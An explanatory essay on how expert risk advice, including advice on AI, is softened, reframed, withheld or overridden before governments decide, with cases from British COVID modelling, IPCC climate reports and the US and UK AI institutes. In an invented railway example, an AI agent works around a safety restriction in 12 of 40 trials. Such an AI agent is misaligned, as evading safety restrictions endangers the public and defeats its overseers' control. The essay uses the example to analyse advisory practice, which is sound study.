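# How technical advice on AI risk survives or is distorted in political decision-making

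## What advice to government is, and how it can be distorted

Governments have to make decisions about dangers that ministers cannot judge for themselves, so they ask specialists whether a new virus will spread, whether a pesticide causes cancer, or whether an AI model would help a stranger break into a power grid. The minister, president, official or whole government that asks is the *principal*, a term from economics and law for the party on whose behalf someone else works. The committee, institute or panel that answers is the *advisory body*. Other people, such as editors, civil servants and press officers, handle the answer before the principal decides, and any of them can change what it seems to mean.

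According to Pamuk (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, independent advisory bodies became a normal part of government only after the Second World War, when the United States began to spend heavily on research. Their members are usually neither elected politicians nor career officials, and their authority rests on expertise and some distance from politics. Pamuk points out that, unlike researchers, advisers mostly weigh studies that others have published, and they must reach claims that a decision maker can treat as true when planning, even where the science is unsettled.

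### Who advises governments on AI risk

The most prominent sources of such advice in December 2026 are these:

- The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the AI Security Institute gives its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe".
- The US centre CAISSI, a unit of the Commerce Department, leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out.
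- The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the published science by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to the research institute IISD.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and the United Nations expects a yearly assessment from them.
- The EU's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, and who alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models, according to the European Commission.

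CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until recently (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The US government has preferred the term "Super Intelligence" for AI since an executive order in September 2026 (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

Pamuk's description of advisers who weigh other people's studies fits the *International AI Safety Report* well, but not CAISSI, which runs its own tests and, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), has a role in testing frontier systems before companies deploy them. An adviser in that position may hold evidence that nobody outside the government and the company has seen, which makes later changes to the advice harder to notice.

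### Assessment and management

Governments deal with dangers through risk assessment and risk management. *Risk assessment* is a technical judgement of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessors are. *Risk management* is the decision about what to do, which also weighs costs, values and politics. For example, assessors would judge whether a particular AI model could walk an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's computers. If it could, officials would still have to decide whether to forbid its release, given that the same model also helps hospitals find their own weak points.

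The US National Research Council gave this division its standard form in 1983, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book after its cover. The background was a run of disputes over cancer-causing chemicals, in which critics suspected agencies of fitting the science to the regulation they wanted. The Council broke assessment into four steps: finding out whether a substance causes harm at all, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people actually meet, and what all this implies for the size of the risk. Choosing among regulatory options came afterwards and belonged to management. (The steps carry over to AI only roughly. Testers can find out whether a model is able to do something harmful, and someone can estimate how many people will have access to it, but there is nothing like the toxicologist's dose-response curve.)

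The Red Book advised agencies to keep scientific assessment distinct from regulatory decisions, both in their thinking and on paper. Readers often remember it as a call to separate scientists from regulators, but it advised against moving the two activities into separate organisations, since assessors need to know what decision their work is for. It also recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding, and mark in it which conclusions rested on science and which on policy.

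The same division of labour appears in the mandates of many advisory bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the United Nations describes the work of its AI panel in nearly the same terms.

### Value judgements inside the assessment

The main criticism of the division is that value judgements enter the assessment too. Evidence never proves a general claim outright, so an assessor has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. A false alarm about a harmless model costs its developer money and deprives users of a useful tool, while missing a dangerous model may lead to deaths. An assessor who demands strong evidence before calling a model dangerous in effect favours the developer, even if unintentionally.

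Kurtulmuş, in *Science-Based Policymaking*, illustrates this with a factory that emits a gas called X, under a government that has promised to close any factory that harms public health. The factory will stay open if nobody has studied X. It will also stay open if researchers have some evidence of harm but report that they do not know, because they fear false alarms more than missed dangers. The same happens if they find that X damages mental well-being but define health as physical health only, or if they report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1% of the population and X harms fewer. Nobody lies in any of these cases, but in most of them a choice that the government never saw determines what it does.

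AI assessors already face choices of this kind. NIST instructs CAISSI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity. This is a sensible way to avoid speculation, but it also sets a threshold of evidence, so a risk that nobody can yet demonstrate will tend to drop out of the assessment. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as summarised by the United Nations (2026), describes this difficulty: governments cannot regulate AI well without evidence, but if they wait for firm evidence they may miss the chance to prevent harm.

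Value judgments can also compound without anyone noticing. In another of Kurtulmuş's examples, a coastal city whose citizens want moderate caution is considering new sea defences. Climate scientists put the chance of a damaging rise in sea level at 15% but report 18% to be on the safe side. Economists estimate the damage at $125 million but report $150 million for the same reason. Each group has raised its figure by 20%, so the expected loss comes to $27 million, 44% more than the $18.75 million that the best estimates give. Estimates of AI risk often have the same structure, with one team judging how likely misuse is and another how much damage it would do.

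Pamuk argues that if a committee tries to avoid value judgements by giving only bare description, its advice stops being useful. If scientists list the chemical changes that acid rain causes in a lake but refuse to call any of them damage, a lay reader cannot tell whether the lake has been harmed. (Similarly, a minister who learns only that a model scored 61% on a hacking benchmark cannot tell whether the model is dangerous.) Pamuk calls this the *paradox of scientific advice*. Advisers owe their authority to neutrality, but the more useful they try to be, the more value judgements they have to make.

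Scholars disagree about the remedy. Pamuk thinks no committee can solve the problem internally, and wants committees designed so that the public can examine their judgements. The philosopher Stephen John, whose argument Kurtulmuş discusses, proposes that governments consult several committees with different values and combine the results, much as a person listens to both a banker and a doctor. Kurtulmuş doubts that this works when one committee's figure has to be multiplied by another's, as in the sea-defence case, and wants advisory bodies to track the value choices across all the evidence.

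In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the advocate, who narrows the principal's choices towards a favourite, with the honest broker, who lays out the range of options and what each would probably lead to, and leaves the choice to the principal. The idea has had some success among practitioners. In *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (2013), a collection introduced by Doubleday and Wilsdon, a former UK chief scientific adviser and others describe the job as that of a conduit or intermediary. An honest broker still makes value judgements, though, in deciding which options to list and which of their effects to mention.

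The distinction between assessment and management is still useful, but assessments are not free of values. It is reasonable to ask advisers to state the value choices they made, so that a principal who disagrees can say so and ask what the answer would have been under different choices. The National Research Council asked for something close to this in 1983.

### How advice changes on the way to a decision

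*Candid advice* states what the advisers believe and how uncertain they really are, whether or not it is welcome. It includes the *caveat*, the part of a finding that explains how the finding could be wrong and what would follow if it were. The table gives five ways candid advice can fail to reach people or fail to decide the outcome. The examples are all invented and concern a government institute that has tested a new AI model.

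| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softening | Weakening a finding's wording or stated likelihood without new evidence | The draft reads "will probably let untrained people break into hospital networks". After a meeting with officials, and no further tests, it reads "could in some circumstances assist with intrusion". |
| Reframing | Changing what a finding seems to be about, by altering its question, context or emphasis | The ministry publishes the hospital finding, word for word, in a paper on national competitiveness. Readers learn mainly that foreign models are just as good at it. |
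| Withholding | Keeping an assessment, or part of it, from people who would otherwise see it | The institute delivers one chapter on hacking and one on biological weapons. The ministry sends parliament the hacking chapter and does not mention the other. |
| Override | A decision that departs from the advice | The institute advises against release. The minister publishes that advice, allows the release anyway and explains why. |
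| Anticipatory softening | Advisers weakening their own text because they expect a bad reception | Nobody asks for any change. The lead author remembers how last year's report went down and deletes "probably" before sending the draft. |

The definition of softening covers only changes made without new evidence. Advisers who lower their estimate after running more tests are doing their job, as are advisers who do so after finding that a colleague's objection was right. Softening can happen openly. Under *line-by-line approval*, which the IPCC uses for its summaries, governments must agree on every sentence, and a sentence may come out weaker as a result. By contrast, the findings of the UN's AI panel do not need UN approval.

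Small changes add up here, as small cautions do. If the scientists and the economists in the sea-defence example had each lowered their figure by a fifth, the city would have seen an expected loss of $12 million, 36% below the best estimate, and each group would have thought its own change was small.

Reframing is harder to object to, because it can leave every sentence unchanged. Anticipatory softening is probably the hardest to detect, since officials make no edit and the only trace may be an early draft or an author's memory. Withholding is sometimes right, because an account of exactly how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker. But a government can usually publish the conclusion without the method, so the need to keep the method secret does not by itself explain withholding the conclusion.

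### Why an override is not a distortion

The table includes overrides because they are one way advice fails to determine what happens. Unlike softening, reframing and withholding, an override doesn't change what people think the advisers found, because decision-makers leave the finding intact and decide differently.

Principals are entitled to do this. An assessment covers how likely and how bad a harm is, but a minister also has to consider what prevention costs, who pays, what the law allows, what else the money could do and what voters were promised. Advisers have no special competence in most of these matters and are not elected. One of Kurtulmuş's conditions for democratic accountability is that the government, not scientists, makes policy. The public then judges how good the government's choices were, given the advice it had.

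That judgement is possible only if the public knows what the advice was, so an override is legitimate when it is open and reasoned. Some systems impose a *duty to give reasons*, which requires a principal who departs from advice to explain why in public. An open override can be politically risky, because the minister has to take responsibility for the decision and will be criticised if things go wrong. A principal who can get the advice softened has no need to override it. Kurtulmuş observes that a government can avoid the risk by shaping the evidence so that a course the public would have opposed looks acceptable.

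Advisers have interests too, and these can lead them to exaggerate risks. An expert who wants a ban, for example, may overstate a danger because an accurate figure would not lead to one. Strengthening a finding without new evidence is a distortion, just as weakening it is.

### A test with four parts

One can check whether advice came through intact by comparing what the evidence supported, what the advisers wrote, what the decision-maker said the advisers wrote, and what the decision-maker did. In an invented case, a transport ministry wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to run the national railway's signalling, and asks an institute how risky that would be.

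| Compare | In the invented case |
| --- | --- |
| What the evidence supported | The agent worked around a safety restriction in 12 of 40 trials. The testers' estimates of the chance of a serious failure in the first year run from 10% to 30%. |
| What the advisers wrote | "We put the chance of a serious failure in the first year at about one in five. We tested on a simplified copy of the network, so the true figure could be higher or lower." |
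| What the principal said they wrote | "Our experts have examined the system and found that a serious failure is unlikely." |
| What the principal did | The ministry gave the agent the whole network and removed the staff who could have taken over by hand. |

The advisers did well, giving a figure in the middle of the testers' range and including the caveat. The minister's statement distorted their advice by replacing "about one in five" with "unlikely" and dropping the caveat. This was not strictly a lie, since an event with a 20% chance is unlikely, but few people would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. Because the statement fits the action, the decision looks as if it followed from the advice, so nobody asks the minister for reasons.

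The minister could have made the same decision honestly by telling parliament that the advisers saw a one-in-five chance of a serious failure, and that the ministry was going ahead because the present signalling fails about as often. That would have been an override of the advice, and anyone who thought the comparison wrong or wanted to keep the staff could have argued against it.

In practice the evidence is the hardest of the four to obtain. Outsiders usually have the principal's statement and the decision, often the published advice, and only sometimes the test results, drafts or minutes. Because assessments contain value judgements, the evidence normally supports a range rather than a single figure. Here, "one in ten" would have been within the range, and advisers might have had a decent argument for it, but "one in a hundred" and "more likely than not" would both have been outside it.

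## Setting the question and choosing the advisers

Advice can pass the four-part test and still mislead if somebody shaped the answer before the advisers started work. Suppose the transport ministry had asked its institute only whether the AI agent would keep trains closer to the timetable than current staff do. Even if the institute had answered truthfully and the minister had quoted the answer in full, nobody would have heard about the 12 trials in which the agent worked around a safety restriction.

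The commissioner is the person who writes the request, usually an official acting for the principal. Commissioners write the *terms of reference*, which state what the advisers are to examine. They often choose the scenarios and usually have a say in who does the work.

### The wording of the request

A narrow question gets a quick answer relevant to the decision and keeps advisers out of matters that ministers should decide. An open question lets advisers raise a danger that nobody in government has thought of, but the reply will be slower and probably vaguer.

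*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found that officials put some questions too narrowly and others too broadly to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, and its subgroups. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that officials often wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup. The advisers on respiratory viruses sometimes got requests that were too broad, and the behavioural scientists got some that were vague. Rewriting the questions delayed the advice.

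Hallett wants officials to screen and refine requests, and to tell advisers what the government is trying to achieve. A government that announces its aims and red lines steers its advisers, but it also steers them by saying nothing. In early March 2020 the modellers were slow to work out in detail what a lockdown would do. One of them, John Edmunds, told the inquiry it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This resembles anticipatory softening, except that the advisers narrowed the options rather than softening the wording.

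Others put more of the blame on politicians. Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022) write in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* that SAGE's experts could not address questions the government had not posed. They add that when England lifted its remaining restrictions in July 2021, the modellers gave no projection of what would happen if the restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked for one. Two of these critics took part in the advisory system, but the first claim is too strong. Hallett records that subgroups could start their own work, that much of SPI-M-O's research had not been commissioned, and that the equivalent Scottish group volunteered advice eight times. Still, a group already swamped with other people's questions can do little with the right to raise its own. A commissioner can get some of both benefits by asking a narrow question and then asking the advisers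 what it should have asked.

### Who gets the invitation

SAGE has no standing members. In January 2020 Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, drew up the first list with SAGE's secretariat, and it included people who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. This was fast and brought in experience, but Vallance acknowledged to the inquiry that choosing "known" experts put diversity at risk. Leon Danon, who sat on SPI-M-O, thought that modellers from two London institutions dominated it and that this made the advice less robust. Lack of time and money also limited who could take part. According to Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural group, only people who could get away from their commitments at work and at home could contribute much.

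Whitty warned against the opposite error. If every group with an interest has a seat, the committee becomes too large for its members to challenge one another. Hallett accepts this, and recommends that the government keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls for applications. Officials would then have a wider choice on the first day of an emergency. (The UN and the EU also invited applications for their AI panels.)

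Choosing the disciplines is harder, because there are good arguments for and against putting economists in the same room as the scientists. *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), a study for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, reports complaints that medical scientists and modellers dominated SAGE. It nevertheless opposes adding economists, because combining different kinds of advice is the job of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. This keeps the assessment of the danger separate from the cost of acting on it. In *A consensus of evidence* (2022), a personal account, SPI-M-O's co-chair Graham Medley suspects that solutions worked out separately for health and for the economy are worse than solutions that consider both at once. Keeping the advice separate only works if somebody combines it, and officials told Sasse and colleagues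 that this was not happening effectively.

### Britain's worst case for the winter of 2020

British emergency planners prepare for a *reasonable worst case*, a scenario that is plausible but bad enough to stretch hospitals and local services. In July 2020 they needed one for the coming winter. According to SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020), a cabinet committee had agreed on three scenarios, and the Cabinet Office commissioned the modellers to quantify one of them.

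The commission specified the course of the epidemic. Infections would double by the end of August and double again in the first half of September. Government measures would then bring R, the average number of people each infected person infects, down to about 1, keeping infections level until the end of October. Infections would start growing again in November. From December, people would cut their contacts outside the home to half the normal level, with schools open.

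The assumption about September matters because infections were to double every two weeks early that month, and six more weeks at that rate would have multiplied them by eight. The scenario was meant to show how bad things could get, but it assumed that ministers would act in time and that their measures would work, and it did not specify those measures.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch finds this strange in a worst case. He concludes that the Cabinet Office "seems to have requested" optimistic assumptions about the government's decisiveness and the effect of its policies. As evidence, he cites the modellers' statement in September that they had agreed the scenario with ministers, and Vallance's remark to a parliamentary committee that they modelled what a unit of the Cabinet Office saw as a reasonable worst case. Birch says the documents do not show what part ministers played.

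The July paper confirms that the Cabinet Office commissioned the assumptions. It does not show that anyone pressured scientists, and SPI-M-O says the modellers, SAGE and the officials agreed the scenarios. SPI-M-O's *Reasonable worst case planning scenario*, the version for planners, includes a notice that SAGE does not decide which scenario the government should plan for.

The modellers also pushed back. They were told to assume that people's contacts in July were about 70% of normal, but declined because real contacts were much lower. They compared three models and chose the one in which the winter measures failed to bring the epidemic under control. They wrote that something worse than the agreed scenario was "a realistic possibility", for example if the policy response was late or weak. In a companion paper, SPI-M-O (2020) warned that infections might spread unnoticed among younger adults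 and that the economic cost of restrictions might delay their introduction. But a planner who looked only at the headline figure of 85,000 deaths by the end of March would have missed all this. The figure appears in the leaked text that The Spectator published in *Covid in winter 2020, a worst-case scenario*.

Medley defends settling a model's assumptions with officials. Government policy changes the course of an epidemic, so a model has to assume some policy, and "do nothing" is a strong assumption too. He therefore considers discussion with officials necessary, and rejects the charge that it gave them undue influence over the evidence.

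The Academy of Medical Sciences made the opposite choice that summer. Its *Public summary* records that Vallance had asked for a worst-case forecast. The Academy supposed that R would rise to 1.7 from September and that the government would not respond, and estimated up to 119,900 hospital deaths by June 2021, excluding those in care homes. This gave ministers an idea of how much depended on their acting, though it was not a forecast either, since no government would have stood by. Planners needed both kinds of scenario, which fits the argument in *Following the science* (Bradley and Roussos, 2021) that focusing on reasonable worst cases loses information relevant to decisions.

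Birch makes a distinction that would have helped. Officials may tell modellers which measures the government is willing to take, but should not tell them that unspecified measures will have a particular effect on the epidemic, because that is a scientific question.

On 20 September, McLean (2020) warned in a one-page briefing for the modellers that both the scenario and the government's plans assumed decisive action in mid-September. Without it, she wrote, the epidemic would exceed the worst case within days. By 14 October, SPI-M-O was warning that infections and hospital admissions in England were exceeding the worst case, according to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre. England went into a second lockdown in November. About 83,000 people died within 28 days of a positive test between the start of September and the start of March. That is close to the scenario's total,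 but it came after two more national lockdowns, which the scenario had not included, and with an unforeseen, more contagious variant.

### Five authors for a climate report

In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five people to write a critical review of climate science: the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five had publicly criticised mainstream climate assessments. They had about two months to write the review. They explain in the preface that they picked topics that had a serious literature, that were within their competence, and that recent assessments had played down or left out.

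That rule would have biased the report even if every sentence in it were correct. A reader who wants to know whether greenhouse gases are dangerous needs all the evidence, but the authors set out to supply only the part that others had neglected.

The Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* on 29 July 2025. The report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that US records do not support claims of worsening hurricanes, floods or droughts. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited this work in support of its proposal to withdraw its 2009 *endangerment finding*. That finding, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, was the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

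More than 85 scientists, organised by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, quickly responded with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the group of citing selectively and misrepresenting the literature. On sea level, for example, the five authors saw no obvious acceleration in the US tide-gauge records taken together, but the oceanographer Christopher Piecuch found in the same records that the rate of rise had roughly doubled in a century. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, used their own money to study whether the emissions endanger Americans, which is the legal test. They concluded in September 2025 that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

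Wright said in his defence that he had chosen the report's authors for their rigour and had not controlled their conclusions. The department also invited public comments on the report. There is a reasonable case for his approach. A *red team*, a group assigned to find weaknesses in an accepted view, can expose errors that a consensus hides, and Sasse and colleagues recommend that governments use the technique more. A new administration that distrusts the existing assessments may also legitimately ask for a critique of them.

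But a red team needs an assessment to criticise, and its readers need to know that it presents only one side. In April 2025 the administration had dismissed the several hundred contributors to the next National Climate Assessment, the government's usual review of climate change. The EPA then used the red team's critique as scientific support for a decision, though that support should come from a balanced assessment.

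The group's formation also broke the law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees advising the US government to have fairly balanced points of view and to open their meetings and records to the public. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy organisations, sued. The department disbanded the group in September 2025 and argued that the Act had not applied to it. In January 2026 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the department had violated the Act. He ruled on how the department had formed and run the group, not on whether its claims about the climate were correct.

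The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, in February 2026, and states and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. The agency said it did not rely on the report and based the repeal instead on an argument about the limits of its legal powers. So the report supported the proposal but not the final decision, and the way Wright chose its five authors probably made it harder to use.

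### From "safety" to "security" at the AI institutes

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary of a new government, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with making chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

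Kyle presented this as a sharper focus and said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. There is a case for a narrower focus, since the institute has few people who can test the most advanced models, and Britain's data-protection and equality regulators already deal with discrimination by automated systems. The focus on security also did not exclude the more speculative dangers. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

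Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He was right about the scope, so if the Security Institute's reports contain little about bias, that does not mean it looked for bias and found none.

The American change went further into vocabulary. The US AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other groups under a standard agreement. In March 2025 Will Knight of *Wired* reported that a new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The institute now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The new version also no longer encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, or on labelling AI-generated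 content. The institute had changed what it asked of its partners without banning the words, but researchers who want to work with a government tend to describe their projects in its terms. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now known as CAISSI.

The administration had reasons for this. A presidential order of January 2025 called for AI systems free from ideological bias, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Supporters could add that "fairness" is a contested value, and that voters had just elected a president who rejected the previous government's understanding of it. If value judgements enter every assessment, a newly elected government may change those its predecessor wrote into the commission.

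That argument justifies changing the question, but it doesn't make the new question neutral. "Ideological bias" is at least as contested as "fairness", and the answer depends on whose ideology the testers look for. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is a legitimate test, but the centre would learn more about ideological bias in general if it also tested American models for the slants that Americans accuse each other of.

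The British government was also more open about its change. Kyle announced what the institute would stop concentrating on, so critics could object the same day. The American wording changed in an agreement with partners, and the wider public learned of it from a reporter.

### Signs of a loaded question

Advisers can look for the following signs of a loaded question before they accept a commission, and readers can look for them afterwards. None of them proves intent, since most can result from haste.

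- An assumption contains part of the answer. The scenario of July 2020 fixed R at about 1 without naming a measure that would achieve it. Advisers can list every input that the commissioner supplied and say which ones they would have set differently.
- The comparison that would embarrass the principal is missing. This may be the case in which the government acts late, or the one in which it leaves the present rules alone. Advisers can offer to run it, and readers can ask why nobody did.
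- The rule for including evidence points in one direction. "Topics that others have neglected" is a fair rule for a critique and a bad one for an assessment.
- Someone who knew the members' earlier work could have predicted the conclusion. It helps to ask who chose them, whether others could apply, and whether anyone on the list was likely to disagree.
- The timetable leaves no room for outside review before the decision. The Department of Energy published its report on the day that the EPA proposed the policy it supported.
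- A subject has dropped out of the remit and no other body has taken it up. Comparing the old and new terms of reference side by side will usually reveal this, including changes of vocabulary.
- The advisers keep repeating what they "were asked" to assume, or publish a second paper about what worries them. SPI-M-O did both in July 2020, and anyone who relied on the scenario should have read the second paper too.

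## Putting uncertain risks into words

Even when advisers are asked a fair question, their findings can weaken as they agree on an answer and write it down, before any official sees them. Committee members need wording they can all accept, scientists are wary of sounding alarmist, and the final text often uses words where the experts had numbers in mind.

### A sentence that everyone can sign

Suppose ten experts are asked how likely a new AI model is to contribute to a serious biological attack within five years. Seven privately put the chance at 10% and three at 40%. If the committee wants a single agreed text, the easiest sentence to agree on is "such an attack cannot be excluded". All ten believe it, but they would also believe it if they all put the chance at 1%, or at 90%. The minister learns almost nothing from it about how likely an attack is, and does not find out that three of the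 experts put the chance four times as high as the others.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that consensus procedures tend to hide extreme outcomes and outlying views, and adds that groups drop alarming possibilities more readily than reassuring ones. One of its examples is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, commonly estimated at about 3°C. In 2005 a very large set of runs of simplified climate models gave a nearly 5% chance that the warming would exceed 8°C. The IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore what such a sensitive climate would mean physically.

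### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and her co-authors call this tendency *erring on the side of least drama*. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, because their profession values restraint and treats emotion as a threat to judgement. Political attacks push the same way. To show that politics cannot be the whole cause, they point to the argument over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea partly because it was so spectacular. (Geology had its own long quarrel with theories of catastrophe, so this may not tell us much about virologists or computer scientists.)

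The team also interviewed scientists who had worked on official assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones they published. Neil Harris, a chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had underplayed the extremes. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Both men describe anticipatory softening. But if Brysse and her co-authors are right about professional habits, advisers would understate a danger even to a minister who wanted to hear about it, and nobody would notice because nobody had applied pressure.

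The record of past projections supports them in part. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. But the IPCC's first report projected more warming than followed, and its next three were about right overall. Its statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a later group of ten specialists. When a *New York Times* op-ed claimed that scientists had got climate change badly wrong, the Harvard climate scientist Alexis Berg replied that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s, according to Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Scientists seem to have underestimated mainly the processes they could not yet model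 well, such as the flow of ice. This should worry AI advisers, because most of what they have to assess cannot yet be modelled well either.

### Eighteen to fifty-nine centimetres

In 2007 the IPCC projected that by the 2090s sea level would be 18 to 59 cm higher than at the end of the twentieth century. This range covered six scenarios, from 18–38 cm in the one with the least warming to 26–59 cm in the one with the most. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea because no model yet covered the key processes (IPCC, 2007). The loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet alone would raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres, though over centuries or millennia.

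Brysse and colleagues reconstruct the authors' four options. The authors could use the existing ice-sheet models and warn that these were unreliable, collect and print several rougher estimates, or present their range as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to count only what they could calculate reasonably well, such as melting glaciers and the expansion of warming water, and to assume that the ice would keep flowing as it did then.

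There were decent reasons for the exclusion. Journals had not yet reviewed the rougher estimates, and some experts thought the recent acceleration was temporary, in which case, according to the IPCC, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. Several authors later told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. The summary also stated the exclusion in the heading of its column of figures. According to the IPCC, the chapter's authors calculated that the flow would add 10 to 20 cm to the upper bound if it sped up in step with warming. They wrote that "larger values cannot be excluded", a phrase that GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* reproduces beside its chart.

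The disclosure did not work. The 2001 range had gone up to 88 cm and the new one stopped at 59 cm, so some journalists reported that the IPCC had lowered its projection. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, had to explain that 59 cm left out part of the possible rise. Soon afterwards individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres. The IPCC had declined to estimate one part of the danger, but had not concluded that the danger was smaller. Readers remembered the number but forgot the caveat in the heading, and most took the missing part to be zero.

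The IPCC also left rapid ice loss out of the tables in its first three reports because it judged a large Antarctic contribution within a century unlikely. In its 2013 report, it included an estimate for ice flow and warned in the text that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might add several tenths of a metre to the projected sea-level rise.

The 2021 report went further. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain the method, which several of them helped devise. They distinguish uncertainty that fits a single probability distribution from *ambiguity*, where reasonable experts looking at the same facts produce different distributions. The IPCC team used four distributions for 2100, including one based on expert judgement and another based on a theory that tall ice cliffs collapse under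 their own weight. They presented a main range, built from processes in which they had medium confidence, alongside a wider one that also included low-confidence processes. For very high emissions the main range was 63 to 101 cm, and the summary added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

This was much better than the 2007 treatment, because the caveat had a number of its own and appeared in the same figure as the main result. Kopp and colleagues point out that people who use these reports copy the figures and tables. National bodies adapt them, and coastal planners then reduce them to one or two scenarios for a building code, losing detail at each stage. A warning that appears only in the text is therefore likely to be lost early.

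### Warnings that went too far

In February 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic, and the agency warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the high clouds on which the destructive reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared.

The chemistry behind NASA's warning about Arctic ozone was sound, and the agency had written "could", but the *Washington Times* accused it of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and even a scientist at another US agency was dismissive. A NASA spokesman then said there would be no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell", so the failed warning made another less likely. The danger was real, and in 2011 the Arctic had an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica. NASA would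 have been in a better position if it had given a rough probability and explained that the risk depended on the air high above the Arctic staying cold into the spring.

The IPCC made a worse error in its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, which stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The claim had no proper scientific source, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. It had understated one risk and overstated another in the same year, so a general rule such as raising every expert estimate a little would not have helped.

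Some advocates overstate risks on purpose because they believe only certainty will move a government. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* disagrees, arguing that uncertainty about climate change is itself sufficient reason to cut emissions, because people sensibly hedge against outcomes that may never happen. By that reasoning, advisers don't need to exaggerate.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

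The IPCC expresses likelihood with a fixed list of phrases. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Phrases suit evidence that is too rough for a precise figure, and scientists who disagree about the figure may agree on the phrase. But readers may not understand the phrases the way the scientists define them.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and used a slider to mark the probability they thought the phrase in each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group got no help. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical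 range printed beside the phrase in every sentence. One of them saw the IPCC's own range and the other saw a narrower one.

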